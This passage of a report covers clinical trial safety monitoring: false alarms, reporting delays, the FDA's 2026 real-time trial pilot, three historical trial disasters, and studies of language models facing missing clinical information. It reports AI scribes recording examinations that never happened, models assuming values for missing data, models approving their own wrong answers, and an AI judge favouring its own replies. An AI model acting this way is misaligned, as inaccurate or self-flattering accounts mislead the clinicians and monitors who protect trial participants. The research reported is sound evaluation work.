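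Searching many types of adverse event raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at the data many times does. Suppose a system scans fifty unrelated types, and each has a 2% chance of producing a cluster as striking as the four cases of atrial fibrillation even if the drug does nothing. The chance of at least one such cluster is then 64%. A monitor who reads "probability 2%" in an alert therefore needs to know how many event types the system searched and how often it had already searched them. If the sponsor listed atrial fibrillation among a few concerns before the trial began, because the drug had disturbed the heart's rhythm in animals, the four cases deserve much more attention.

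### Why recent weeks look safe

Events reach the database late, for all the reasons that the arthritis patient's hospital admission did. In a larger invented trial, ten serious adverse events occur every week. Sites report 40% of them in the same week, 30% in the next, 20% in the third and the last 10% in the fourth. By the end of week 8, the database looks like this:

| Week in which the events occurred | Events that occurred | Events reported by the end of week 8 |
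|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 |

The trial has not become safer. But if the sponsor had lowered the dose at the start of week 7, an AI system could report that serious events had since fallen from about ten a week to between five and six, and recommend keeping the lower dose. The same drop will appear at the end of any such table, whatever the data cut-off date.

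An analyst who knows the usual delays can correct for them. Only 40% of week 8's events should have been reported by now, so four reports suggest ten events. The estimate is fragile, because one more report would raise it to 12.5, and the delays change when a site loses its coordinator or closes for a holiday. A cruder method is to leave out both the events and the exposure from the last three weeks. Leaving out only the events would make the rate too low, because the person-years would still include those weeks.

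Late reports mostly add cases, although doctors sometimes withdraw a diagnosis, so incomplete reporting casts much more doubt on a low early count than on a high one. If week 8 already had fifteen reports, the monitor could conclude that the week was unusually bad without waiting for the rest.

### The FDA's real-time trials

Faster data would shorten these delays. On 28 April 2026, the FDA announced two trials that report selected safety signals and endpoints to the agency as they occur. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a Phase 2 study of people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a Phase 1b study in small cell lung cancer. The agency met with each sponsor beforehand to set the criteria for a reportable signal.

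In a conventional trial, site staff copy data from the medical record into a separate system, the sponsor pools the data, and the FDA receives them later. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026), Paradigm Health's software takes the data directly from electronic health records and other sources, checks them against the FDA's criteria, and sends the sponsor and the FDA only the signals and data needed for a regulatory decision. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, told Reuters that the FDA was not seeking raw patient records. In *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026), Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, lists a fever, a hospital admission and a shrinking tumour among the examples of what reviewers would see.

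"Real time" is a loose description, because Paradigm Health's chief executive, Kent Thoelke, promised signals "in days, rather than months" in the company's announcement (Paradigm Health (2026)).

AI's role is less clear than the publicity suggests. Paradigm Health calls its platform AI-powered, but says only that it produces signals by evaluating data "algorithmically" against set criteria. *Ochsner Health, Paradigm Health Partnership Expands Clinical Trial Access* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that in the company's patient recruitment work, the software reads doctors' notes, pathology reports and imaging. The trial software also draws on unstructured sources, so it probably uses AI to extract facts from text and then applies fixed rules to them. Neither the FDA nor the company said that the software proposes what to do about a signal.

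The FDA has "received and validated" signals from AstraZeneca's trial only. When the agency announced this, Amgen was still choosing its final sites. The FDA concluded that the technical framework for sharing signals is feasible, which is a useful result about moving data from a hospital to a regulator. The result does not measure accuracy, and the announcement included no figures for the number of signals, missed events or false alarms.

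### The case for speed

The officials' case mostly concerns how long it takes to develop a drug. According to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, Makary blamed paperwork and similar chores for 45% of the time between a drug's Phase 1 trial and the sponsor's application for approval, and called it "dead time". Walsh saw an opportunity to cut total trial time by 20%, 30% or even 40%. The FDA also hopes to shorten the pause between phases. These figures don't measure how much sooner anyone would detect a harm.

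Officials expect quicker feedback about possible dangers to participants, ABC News (2026) reported. In the arthritis case, software connected to the hospital's records could have flagged the woman's admission over the weekend, before the investigator heard of it on Monday. But if her husband had driven her to a hospital outside the network, the software would have found no record of the admission, and its output would have been the same as if she were well.

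A sponsor already has to report an unexpected, life-threatening suspected reaction within 7 days, so Makary's complaint that key signals "can take years to reach the FDA" does not apply to every kind of harm. Real-time reporting would save the most time on treatment results, reactions already listed in the investigator's brochure, and events common in the patients under study. To judge those common events, the FDA would have to compare rates, which requires denominators as well as signals.

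### The worry about immature signals

Walsh wants the agency to rethink how much data it needs, and asked at the launch, "Can we make a decision based on less information?" For some decisions it surely can, since much of what sponsors submit would never change the outcome. But a message that a fourth participant has been hospitalized doesn't include the number of people exposed, their time on the drug or the background rate. The FDA could get these figures from the sponsor, and perhaps does, but its announcement didn't specify whether they accompany the signals or whether reviewers see which treatment arm the participant is in.

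In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, a June 2026 article in the trade publication Clinical Leader, Schell reports that critics worry the RTCT model could create pressure to react to immature signals and blur the line between sponsors and regulators. One critic, the inspection consultant Sarah Moeller, objects that sending data quickly doesn't ensure that anyone has monitored or queried them, or that the data monitoring committee has reviewed them. These checks take time because people have to make them. For example, a hospital record might list "rule out heart attack" as the reason for a test, and software could report a heart attack to the FDA before the normal result came back.

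The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, raised the same issue when it asked the FDA whether real-time access means raw health records, uncleaned trial data, or data that the sponsor has released after checking them against the source and resolving queries. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes this and other responses. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed. Walker's *FDA sets out plans for real-time clinical trials* quotes an observer who said that the data are now continuous but "the decision frameworks haven't caught up".

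The critics' concern has a statistical basis, because repeated looks at accumulating data raise the chance of a false alarm. A regulator that sees a trial's data continuously can look as often as it likes, and the FDA, unlike a monitoring committee, can order the trial to stop. Fear of stopping too early was one reason the RECOVERY committee kept its interim results from the UK regulator. Agreeing on the criteria for a signal in advance, as the FDA did with both sponsors, limits which events count, but it would take a stopping boundary to limit how often someone acts on the running total.

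Early trials make this harder because they are small and many have no control group. Without one, reviewers depend entirely on an outside background rate. Sponsors also seem to see less value in real-time review for small, closely monitored first-in-human studies. Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus* summarizes a Paradigm Health analysis of all 20 comments that sponsors filed with the FDA, which found this reservation alongside unanimous support for the move to real-time review. Paradigm Health sells the technology, so its finding of unanimous support deserves some caution, but the reservation is more credible because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

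### The wider pilot

Alongside the two trials, FDA proposed a broader programme in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), covering AI for recruitment, dose escalation, safety monitoring and decisions about whether a trial should proceed. That goes well beyond sending signals quickly, and BIO told the agency that it couldn't tell whether the programme's main aim was real-time data or the use of AI.

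Many of the FDA's questions concern how to judge success, including how to measure the time taken to detect and respond to safety signals, how to assess whether data have become more complete, and what to compare the AI-supported trials with. The FDA did not ask specifically about false alarms, although a question about the accuracy of AI models could cover them. Detection time alone is a risky measure, because a system that raised an alarm after every second case would detect real harms very early but would also interrupt many trials of safe drugs.

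The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, wants the FDA to hold its own AI to the standards it sets for industry. PhRMA asked for documented assessments of the agency's tools and for a person to review their output before it influences a regulatory decision.

The FDA had planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. It then extended the comment period to 29 June (FDA (2026)), and almost 240 organizations and individuals responded. Makary and Walsh both left the agency soon after the launch. On 21 August, Thoelke still spoke of joining future rounds. In *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, a November review of federal initiatives, Schell described the two original trials and the request for information, and wrote that a meaningful saving of time "remains to be demonstrated". As of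 early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have named any participants in the wider pilot.

The agency's Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot, which began accepting applications on 15 September (FDA (2026)), is a different programme that is easy to confuse with this one. It is meant to shorten the time from identifying a drug to first testing it in people (FDA (2026)), and it does not involve monitoring participants in real time.

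Thoelke says the AstraZeneca and Amgen trials have used the platform since December 2025, so there could be almost a year of signals to study. Neither company nor the FDA appears to have published results from these signals. A useful first report would compare the signals with the events each site confirmed. It would also give the number of events the software missed, the number that doctors later withdrew, and the days each signal saved.

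## Trials in which missing information misled people

Nobody has yet published a detailed inquiry into an AI system's advice in an ongoing trial. But inquiries and journal editors have reconstructed how people made decisions in three trials that went badly wrong, none of which involved AI. In each, the available record seemed to support continuing.

| Trial | What was missing | Who had it | Could anyone have obtained it in time? |
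|---|---|---|---|
| Fialuridine, United States, 1993 | The drug's effect on the liver after two months | Nobody | Probably not |
| Fialuridine | How slowly the body clears the drug | Nobody, although blood samples were in a freezer | Not before mid-June, when a sensitive enough test was ready |
| BIA 10-2474, France, 2016 | The condition of a volunteer in hospital | The hospital | Yes, by telephone |
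| Rofecoxib (VIGOR), published in 2000 | Three heart attacks | At least two of the article's authors | Yes, months before publication |

These cases can't show how often incomplete information leads to harm, because nobody holds an inquiry when a team gives the next dose without calling the hospital and no one is harmed.

### Fialuridine for hepatitis B, 1993

In spring 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial of fialuridine in 15 people with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. They were to take the drug for 24 weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), the report of an independent inquiry, describes eight encouraging weeks in which side effects were mild and the amount of virus in the blood fell steeply.

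By mid-June, three patients had stopped taking the drug because of side effects. On 25 June, 17 days after the last dose, one of them developed liver failure and lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The investigators halted the trial the next day. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995) report in *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)* that seven patients had severe liver damage that kept getting worse after they stopped the drug. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

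A rise in ALT, the usual warning sign, was ambiguous in these patients because in hepatitis B it can also mean that the immune system is destroying infected cells. Such a rise, called a flare, often accompanies successful treatment. In an earlier fialuridine trial, enzymes had risen while the virus disappeared, and the investigators took the rise as a sign of success. The much smaller rise in participants without hepatitis B gave this interpretation some support. The fatal toxicity later caused liver failure with little change in the enzymes and only mild jaundice. The blood tests used in Hy's law could therefore have raised a false alarm early on and later missed the fatal toxicity.

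Three earlier trials had tested fialuridine or fiacitabine, a related drug that the body converts into fialuridine. Some participants died months after treatment, and each death had a plausible explanation besides the drug.

| Earlier trial | Length of treatment | Deaths that later drew attention | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R89, people with HIV | Up to 4 weeks | One, with liver failure, 11 weeks after the last dose | Hepatitis B, another viral infection, HIV medicine |
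| R90, people with HIV, some also with hepatitis B | 14 days, sometimes repeated | Three of the four people who took a second course: two with liver failure, one with pancreatitis | Severe underlying disease, newer medicines |
| R91, people with hepatitis B | 28 days | "Patient 4D", four months after treatment, with lactic acidosis, pancreatitis and a fatty liver | Gallbladder surgery after treatment |

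These deaths look like a pattern when viewed together, but the R90 investigators had heard about only two of the three deaths in their trial. In November 1993, an internal FDA task force proposed "worst-case" analyses, which would assume that the drug had caused every adverse event, including those that occurred after a trial had ended. The Institute of Medicine strongly disagreed because such analyses would ignore evidence for other causes.

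The Institute also checked whether counting deaths would have given a warning. It assumed that, without the drug, 10% to 20% of the patients with HIV would die each year, and 2% to 4% of those with hepatitis B alone. Only the 1993 trial showed a convincing excess, and those deaths all came after the investigators had stopped the trial. The method is weak in small trials such as R91, which followed 24 participants for six months. The expected number of deaths was between 0.24 and 0.48, so at least one death would occur by chance 21% to 38% of the time.

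The combination of symptoms was a better clue than the number of deaths, but it is much easier to recognize in hindsight. The Institute calls patient 4D's death the first unequivocal one from fialuridine, "with our current knowledge". The NIH team had found his illness puzzling and discussed it with the sponsor, pathologists, the ethics board and the FDA before starting the new trial. They told participants in person that the drug might have killed him, although the consent form did not list death as a risk. Because they remembered his case, they stopped the trial within a day of seeing a similar one.

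While the trial was running, in March and April 1993, the drug company Eli Lilly gave fialuridine to 16 healthy people, and two had raised liver enzymes. Neither had hepatitis B, so a flare of that disease could not explain the rises. Some critics argue that Lilly should have stopped every fialuridine trial. The Institute disagreed, because both people felt well and had taken only 10 mg in total, whereas earlier patients had apparently tolerated 100 mg to more than 1,000 mg.

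An older test had put the drug's half-life, the time in which its level in the blood falls by half, at one to four hours. A more sensitive test, ready in mid-June, put it at 28 to 30 hours using blood samples from that study. After a day, less than 2% of the drug in the blood would remain with a four-hour half-life, compared with 56% with a 29-hour half-life. Patients who took it three times a day could therefore accumulate far more than anyone expected. The Institute thought the longer half-life alone would not have justified stopping a treatment that seemed to work.

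The Institute found no negligence and doubted that its recommendations would have prevented the disaster. But one of them is relevant when a harm may be delayed: before a long trial, sponsors should consider whether the evidence of safety justifies enrolling many patients at once. The NIH had quickly enrolled 11 people who had taken fialuridine before. Starting with two or three and waiting would have delayed the results, but it would have exposed fewer people to a harm that nobody could yet detect.

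### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the first trial in people, and a French contractor, Biotrial, ran it in Rennes. Healthy volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, or up to 20 mg a day for ten days, without a serious adverse event. On 6 January 2016, six new volunteers started taking 50 mg a day and two started taking a placebo.

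On Sunday 10 January, after the fifth dose, one man became ill. A doctor at Biotrial saw him four times that day, and by evening his symptoms were alarming enough to send him to the city's university hospital. *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation d'un essai clinique* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), the report of a French government inquiry, includes chronologies from Biotrial and the hospital that together show what each side knew. The Glasgow score in the table measures consciousness from 3 to 15, where 15 is fully alert.

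| Time | At Biotrial | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 20:40 | The doctor due to give Monday's doses learns of the transfer | |
| 21:28 | | The volunteer arrives |
| About 22:00 | The night doctor refuses to take him back | A doctor asks whether he could return to Biotrial, because beds are short |
| Monday 05:12 | | His Glasgow score is 14 |
| 07:30 | | Staff call the neurology resident back |
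| 07:55 | The night doctor mentions the refusal at handover | |
| 08:00 | The other seven volunteers receive their sixth dose | |
| About 09:00 | A doctor phones for news, and the hospital promises to call back | |
| 09:56 | | His Glasgow score is 8 |
| About 12:00 | The principal investigator visits and learns that the drug is a possible cause | |
| Afternoon | Bial and Biotrial stop the dosing | |

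The man died on 17 January. Four of the five other volunteers on the drug developed neurological problems.

Biotrial's staff told the inspectors that they had expected the hospitalized volunteer back, that the hospital had not called, and that "nobody asked the question". They had no written procedure for this situation. The protocol said when to stop increasing the dose, such as when half of a group had severe adverse events, but not when to stop dosing within a group, so the staff were following it when they continued dosing.

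Biotrial argued that no rule required it to ask for news, that the hospital's doctors had a duty to inform it, and that nobody had established the cause by 8:00. d'Autume and Duhamel answered that it was Biotrial's duty to protect the other volunteers. Biotrial's own transfer letter had mentioned a possible link with the drug, which suggests that Biotrial had recognized the possibility but had not acted on it. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), from an expert panel set up by the French medicines agency, instead inferred from Monday's dosing that Biotrial had not considered a link possible.

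The inspectors' case includes some hindsight. They cite the fall in the man's Glasgow score from 14 to 8 as something Biotrial would have learned by asking, but the hospital recorded the score of 8 almost two hours after the dosing. If Biotrial had called at 7:45, it would have learned that he was no better, that a neurologist was returning to see him and that nobody had a diagnosis.

Biotrial had enough reason to delay the dose without calling, because a healthy man had developed an unexplained illness of the nervous system while taking a drug that acts on the brain. The other volunteers had nothing to gain medically from the next dose, and the trial would have lost only some data by waiting. A call might have justified resuming the trial later, for example if a scan had shown an unrelated cause, but no answer could have made it urgent to dose at 8:00.

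The emergency doctors knew that their patient was in a trial but had no details of the drug, although a summary of the protocol had been in the hospital's intensive care office since July 2015. Biotrial did not tell the other volunteers how he was, even though their consent form promised them any significant new information. On Tuesday evening, one of those volunteers reported symptoms that had begun the previous Friday. Staff had asked about adverse events every morning, but volunteers may not mention a symptom because they think it is minor or want to stay in the trial.

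The decision to give 50 mg also rested on incomplete data. The protocol allowed Biotrial to choose the dose before the blood levels from the 20 mg group were ready, so the latest results came from the 10 mg group. Biotrial could not tell from these that drug levels were rising faster than the dose. ANSM's panel also criticized the jump from 20 mg to 50 mg, which was steeper than the earlier doublings. The trial's results showed that 5 mg already blocked the target enzyme almost completely, whereas animal studies had suggested that this would take 10 to 40 mg. Biotrial and Bial could have waited for the missing blood levels and asked what purpose a dose ten times higher than 5 mg would serve.

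The people running the Rennes trial could not have known how the drug would injure the brain. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, US and European regulators took nearly 18 months to conclude that the harm came from effects outside the drug's intended target. It is less clear whether the animal studies gave a warning. A 2026 review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, highlights weakness and poor coordination in animals, even at doses below the toxic range. Poor coordination looks much more significant in hindsight, however, and ANSM's panel had found nothing in the animal data that predicted such a specific brain injury.

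### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial, 2000

VIGOR compared rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, with the older drug naproxen. According to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial included 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and those on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries. They also had more heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results on 23 November 2000.

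The article comparing rofecoxib with naproxen counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000, but stomach events for about a month longer. In that extra time, three more people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, and nobody on naproxen did. Five years later, *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), gave the figures with and without the three cases and separated out the patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin to protect their hearts.

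| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, three omitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, three included | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No reason for aspirin, three omitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No reason for aspirin, three included | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The warning was already visible without the three heart attacks that occurred after the cut-off. If the drugs had carried the same risk, at least 17 of the 21 earlier heart attacks would have fallen in the rofecoxib group only about 0.4% of the time. The heart attack rate on rofecoxib was also similar in the extra month, at 7.8 per 1,000 person-years (three in 383 person-years), compared with 7.3 before the cut-off.

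The omission had a larger effect on who appeared to be at risk. All three omitted patients belonged to the group with no reason to take aspirin. Without them, the danger seemed confined to people who should have been taking aspirin, a conclusion that Curfman and colleagues call misleading. A doctor could have inferred that rofecoxib was safe for everyone else. Even with the three cases included, the result for this group doesn't prove harm, but the range extends to almost 13 times the risk, which is too high to be reassuring.

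The article also presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen rather than a harm from rofecoxib. VIGOR had no placebo group, as readers in 2000 could see, so its results could not show which explanation was right. Later observational studies estimated that naproxen lowers the risk of a heart attack by about 14%. That effect alone would produce a relative risk of about 1.2, not the 4 or 5 seen in VIGOR.

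The editors learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, and assumed that the authors had heard about them too late to include them in the article. A memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which emerged in litigation, showed that at least two authors had known more than four months before publication, when the article still had two revisions to go. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

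Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the independent monitoring board had chosen the cut-off date for heart events. Merck likewise said that the three cases fell after a date set in advance and so did not belong in the main analysis. Setting the date in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from choosing the one that gives the best result. But it doesn't explain why the benefit had a later cut-off than the harm, and the authors could have kept the main analysis as planned and added a sentence about the three later heart attacks.

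### What an AI system might have added

No published test shows how an AI system would have handled these records as they stood at the time, so the discussion below is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

In Rennes, a system with access to the transfer letter, the handover notes and the dosing schedule could have pointed out at 7:55 that the last news of the volunteer was almost ten hours old, and advised the doctor to call before giving the next dose. But someone would have had to set it up to look for missing news, because a system that checked only whether the protocol allowed the dose would have correctly reported that it did. A paper checklist could also have prompted the doctor to call.

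AI could have been more useful a few weeks earlier, when Bial and Biotrial chose the 50 mg dose. It could have compared the planned dose with the result for 5 mg and noted that the blood levels from the 20 mg group were missing. It could also have found that two volunteers on 10 mg had briefly had blurred vision, which d'Autume and Duhamel thought should have led to closer neurological monitoring. No system could have found the symptoms that a volunteer chose not to mention until Tuesday.

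An AI system trained on the medical literature of 1993 would probably have missed the same warning signs as the fialuridine investigators, because it would have learned that rising enzymes could be a good sign in hepatitis B. It might have connected the deaths in the earlier trials if someone had given it all the records, including the death that the R90 investigators hadn't heard about. Its conclusion would still have depended on its instructions. It would have come close to the FDA task force's view if told to treat the drug as a possible cause of every death, and it might have agreed with the Institute of Medicine if told to weigh the alternatives.

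In VIGOR, an AI system's count of heart attacks on rofecoxib would have depended on which data it received. It would have correctly counted 17 in the dataset prepared for the article, but could have counted 20 with the full safety records. If it had both cut-off dates, it could have flagged the difference, but it could not have made the authors explain it.

The experts in these cases accepted explanations that seemed reasonable, such as that rising enzymes meant the treatment was working or that the hospital would call if something was wrong. A physician who reviews an AI system's advice adds protection only where the two make different mistakes, and with fialuridine they would probably have made the same one. In Rennes, an AI system would not have assumed that the hospital would call unless its instructions or the notes encouraged that assumption. But if the notes had described the transfer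 as a precaution, as Biotrial's director later did in the press, the system might have concluded, as the staff did, that there was little cause for concern.

Testing current models on these three cases would not show whether they can detect missing information, because the cases are very likely in their training data. A model given the name BIA 10-2474 could advise stopping because it recalled the death, not because it detected the missing news. A fair test would need disguised or unpublished cases, including some in which the same gap turned out to be harmless. Otherwise, a model that always advised stopping would get a perfect score.

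## How language models behave when clinical information is missing

Researchers have tested whether language models detect missing information in incomplete clinical cases, using exam questions, invented patients and ordinary requests for medical advice. These tests did not involve trial monitoring, so error rates in case review may differ. The same kinds of errors are still worth checking for in case review, because a first report of a serious adverse event has similar gaps.

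### Filling the gap

In ClinDet-Bench, published in February 2026, Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on 94 short cases based on 16 clinical scores. They tested each model only on scores it had first explained correctly, so its mistakes should not be due to ignorance of the rules. For each case, the model had to answer that the patient met a criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that it could not tell.

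Some of the missing information did not affect the answer, such as muscle tone in the newborn's Apgar score. Other gaps, such as the four missing blood results in the pancreatitis case, could have changed the answer, so the correct response was "unable to determine".

With complete information, every model was right at least 93% of the time. When missing information left the answer undetermined, accuracy under a plain prompt ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 (3 of 28 cases) to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick.

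Watanabe and colleagues classified the 125 wrong answers that the models gave when asked to reason step by step. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, often by treating a condition that the case did not mention as absent. In reports without dates, GPT-5.2 similarly assumed that the drug came before the event. In another 18 of the 125 answers, the model declined or chose the more serious category just because an item was missing, without checking whether it mattered. The final answer was always one of three fixed phrases, so anyone who read only the final answer would not see any assumptions behind it.

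Commercial products also fill in missing clinical information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Trial site staff who received such a note could copy an invented finding into the case report form.

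Watanabe and colleagues did not test any people, including doctors, on ClinDet-Bench. They reasoned that people could in theory score 100% because the answers follow from fixed rules. A busy doctor might also assume that an unmentioned condition is absent, which is often true in ordinary case descriptions. The assumption is much riskier in a safety report, where a blank may mean that nobody asked about the condition.

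### What a warning changes

Watanabe and colleagues tried three prompts. The first asked only for an answer, and the second asked the model to think step by step. The third added a warning that a mistake could send the user to prison, and told the model to choose "unable to determine" if it was unsure. The table combines the results for all eight models.

| Prompt | Correct with complete information | Correct when the gap did not matter | Correct when the gap mattered |
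|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 89% | 44% |
| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Step by step, with a warning | 99% | 86% | 64% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped a little with harmless gaps and considerably with important ones. Adding the warning produced 20 more correct refusals, but 8 fewer correct answers in cases the models could have settled. This is probably because a general warning makes a model more willing to decline in every case, without helping it work out whether the missing item could change the result.

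Watanabe and colleagues conclude that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless refusals, but their results for individual models are more encouraging. Compared with the plain prompt, the warning reduced correct answers to settled cases in only two models, Llama 4 Maverick (from 81% to 62%) and DeepSeek-R1 (from 80% to 72%). Gemini 3 Pro answered every settled case correctly under all three prompts, while its correct refusals rose from 43% to 67%.

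Milder warnings seem to do very little. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues added notes to 500 medical exam questions. The strongest note said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. The five models' accuracy and reported confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's average confidence went from 81% to 80%. But the questions were as complete as before, so a model that ignored the note was arguably right to do so.

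In a trial, a needless refusal usually becomes a query to a site. If an AI system refuses to classify the man with a raised ALT and normal bilirubin because his ALP is missing, the medical monitor may wait for a result that cannot change the classification. A few such queries are acceptable in exchange for catching more of the important gaps, but if there are hundreds, sites will take longer to answer the queries that matter.

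### Asking a question or handing the case over

When a model declines to answer, one more fact might settle the matter, or a doctor might need to take over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) tested asking for more information and deferring to a clinician as separate responses. The researchers showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, which gave 200 states. In every state, the model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer. The researchers did not tell it how much evidence remained hidden.

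At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states, including 37 of the 50 that showed all the evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases when it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in half of cases when it had all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra, which ran with its reasoning turned off, deferred more often than Gemini. A sponsor that switched from one of these models to another could therefore get a different kind of response to the same file.

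Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 states, they compared the effect of answering Qwen's chosen question with that of answering one picked at random from the same patient's hidden evidence.

| Result | After Qwen's own question | After a random question |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Made a correct diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Correct when it made a diagnosis | 65% | 67% |

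The difference of six percentage points in correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance. Asking the questions it chose may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but those diagnoses were no more reliable. In 24 of the 105 states, the randomly chosen question was the same as Qwen's, which makes any advantage harder to detect. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. Yang and Wu drew only one random question per state, so a larger test could still find a modest benefit.

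The extra choices also did not make Qwen safer overall. When it could only diagnose or abstain, Qwen made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. Adding the options to ask or defer corrected or avoided 14 of the wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones. Some of those 43 cases went to a clinician, who might well have reached the same diagnosis later. The study cannot show how often deferring was the right decision because nobody had labelled the best action for each state.

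Asking for missing information is harder in a trial than in this experiment. Qwen chose from a list of questions that all had answers, and it received each answer at once. A trial site may take a week to reply and may not know the answer. Yang and Wu also cite an earlier test, MediQ, in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. A sponsor could avoid some of these problems by writing the questions itself for events it expects, such as asking about herbal products and paracetamol when liver enzymes rise.

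### How much to trust a model's confidence

A monitor may not be able to identify doubtful answers by asking the model to check them. Watanabe and colleagues showed each model its own answers in a new session and asked whether they were correct. Under the plain prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to cases with an important gap, although only 11 were right. GPT-4o approved all 30 of its answers, of which 17 were right.

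Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in their 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option 19% of the time and the older GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, chose it 24% of the time and reported an average confidence of 99.8%. GPT-5's reported confidence was more informative, averaging 69% in this experiment and 81% when the correct answer was available. GPT-5 gave wrong answers with high confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

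The researchers removed an answer rather than a fact about the patient, so these results are weaker evidence about missing clinical information than the study's title suggests. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and the options omit vitamin C, a reader still has enough information to reject every option, which makes "insufficient information" an odd choice.

In the July study *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) gave models a better option, "None of the other answers is correct," and told them in the prompt that such an option existed. Four newer models chose a wrong answer on 6% to 18% of 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When Afrasyab instead removed the description of the patient and offered an option for insufficient information, they chose a wrong answer 10% to 20% of the time. The same models answered 92% to 96%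 of the original questions correctly, so they rarely lacked the medical knowledge.

Results also depended heavily on the questions. When Afrasyab removed patient descriptions from a second exam collection, the models chose a definite answer 86% to 92% of the time. Those questions were short, and many could be answered without the description, so the high rate was due to a fault in the test rather than the models.

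### Who decides whether an answer was cautious enough

Unlike multiple-choice questions, medical advice in prose has no answer key, so researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and collected replies from four models. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. It failed if it gave a confident answer as though nothing were missing.

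| Model | Failure rate when GPT-5.5 was the judge | Failure rate when the judges were the three models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it graded its own replies and third when the other models graded them. Part of the difference is that it graded every model leniently. After allowing for that, Afrasyab still found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own replies by about 11 percentage points, though the sample is too small to establish this for GPT-5.5 alone. A vendor that tests its product with a judge model from the same company may report a failure rate that is too low.

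The AI judges were also more lenient than clinicians. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges each passed between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four AI judges had passed, so unanimous approval by AI judges is not a safe substitute for a clinician's review.

The two clinicians also often disagreed with each other. One may have wanted the model to ask for the missing information before giving any advice, while the other accepted conditional advice that clearly stated what was unknown. Both policies are defensible, but a sponsor has to choose one before it can measure whether its system follows it. Conditional advice is probably safer for an urgent event, because advising the site to stop the drug and repeat the blood test while the missing information is found is better than only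 asking a question.

Afrasyab was the study's only author, ran the company that funded it and served as a third rater. The finding that AI judges are more lenient than the stricter clinician does not depend on Afrasyab's ratings.

### Recommendations that leave out an action

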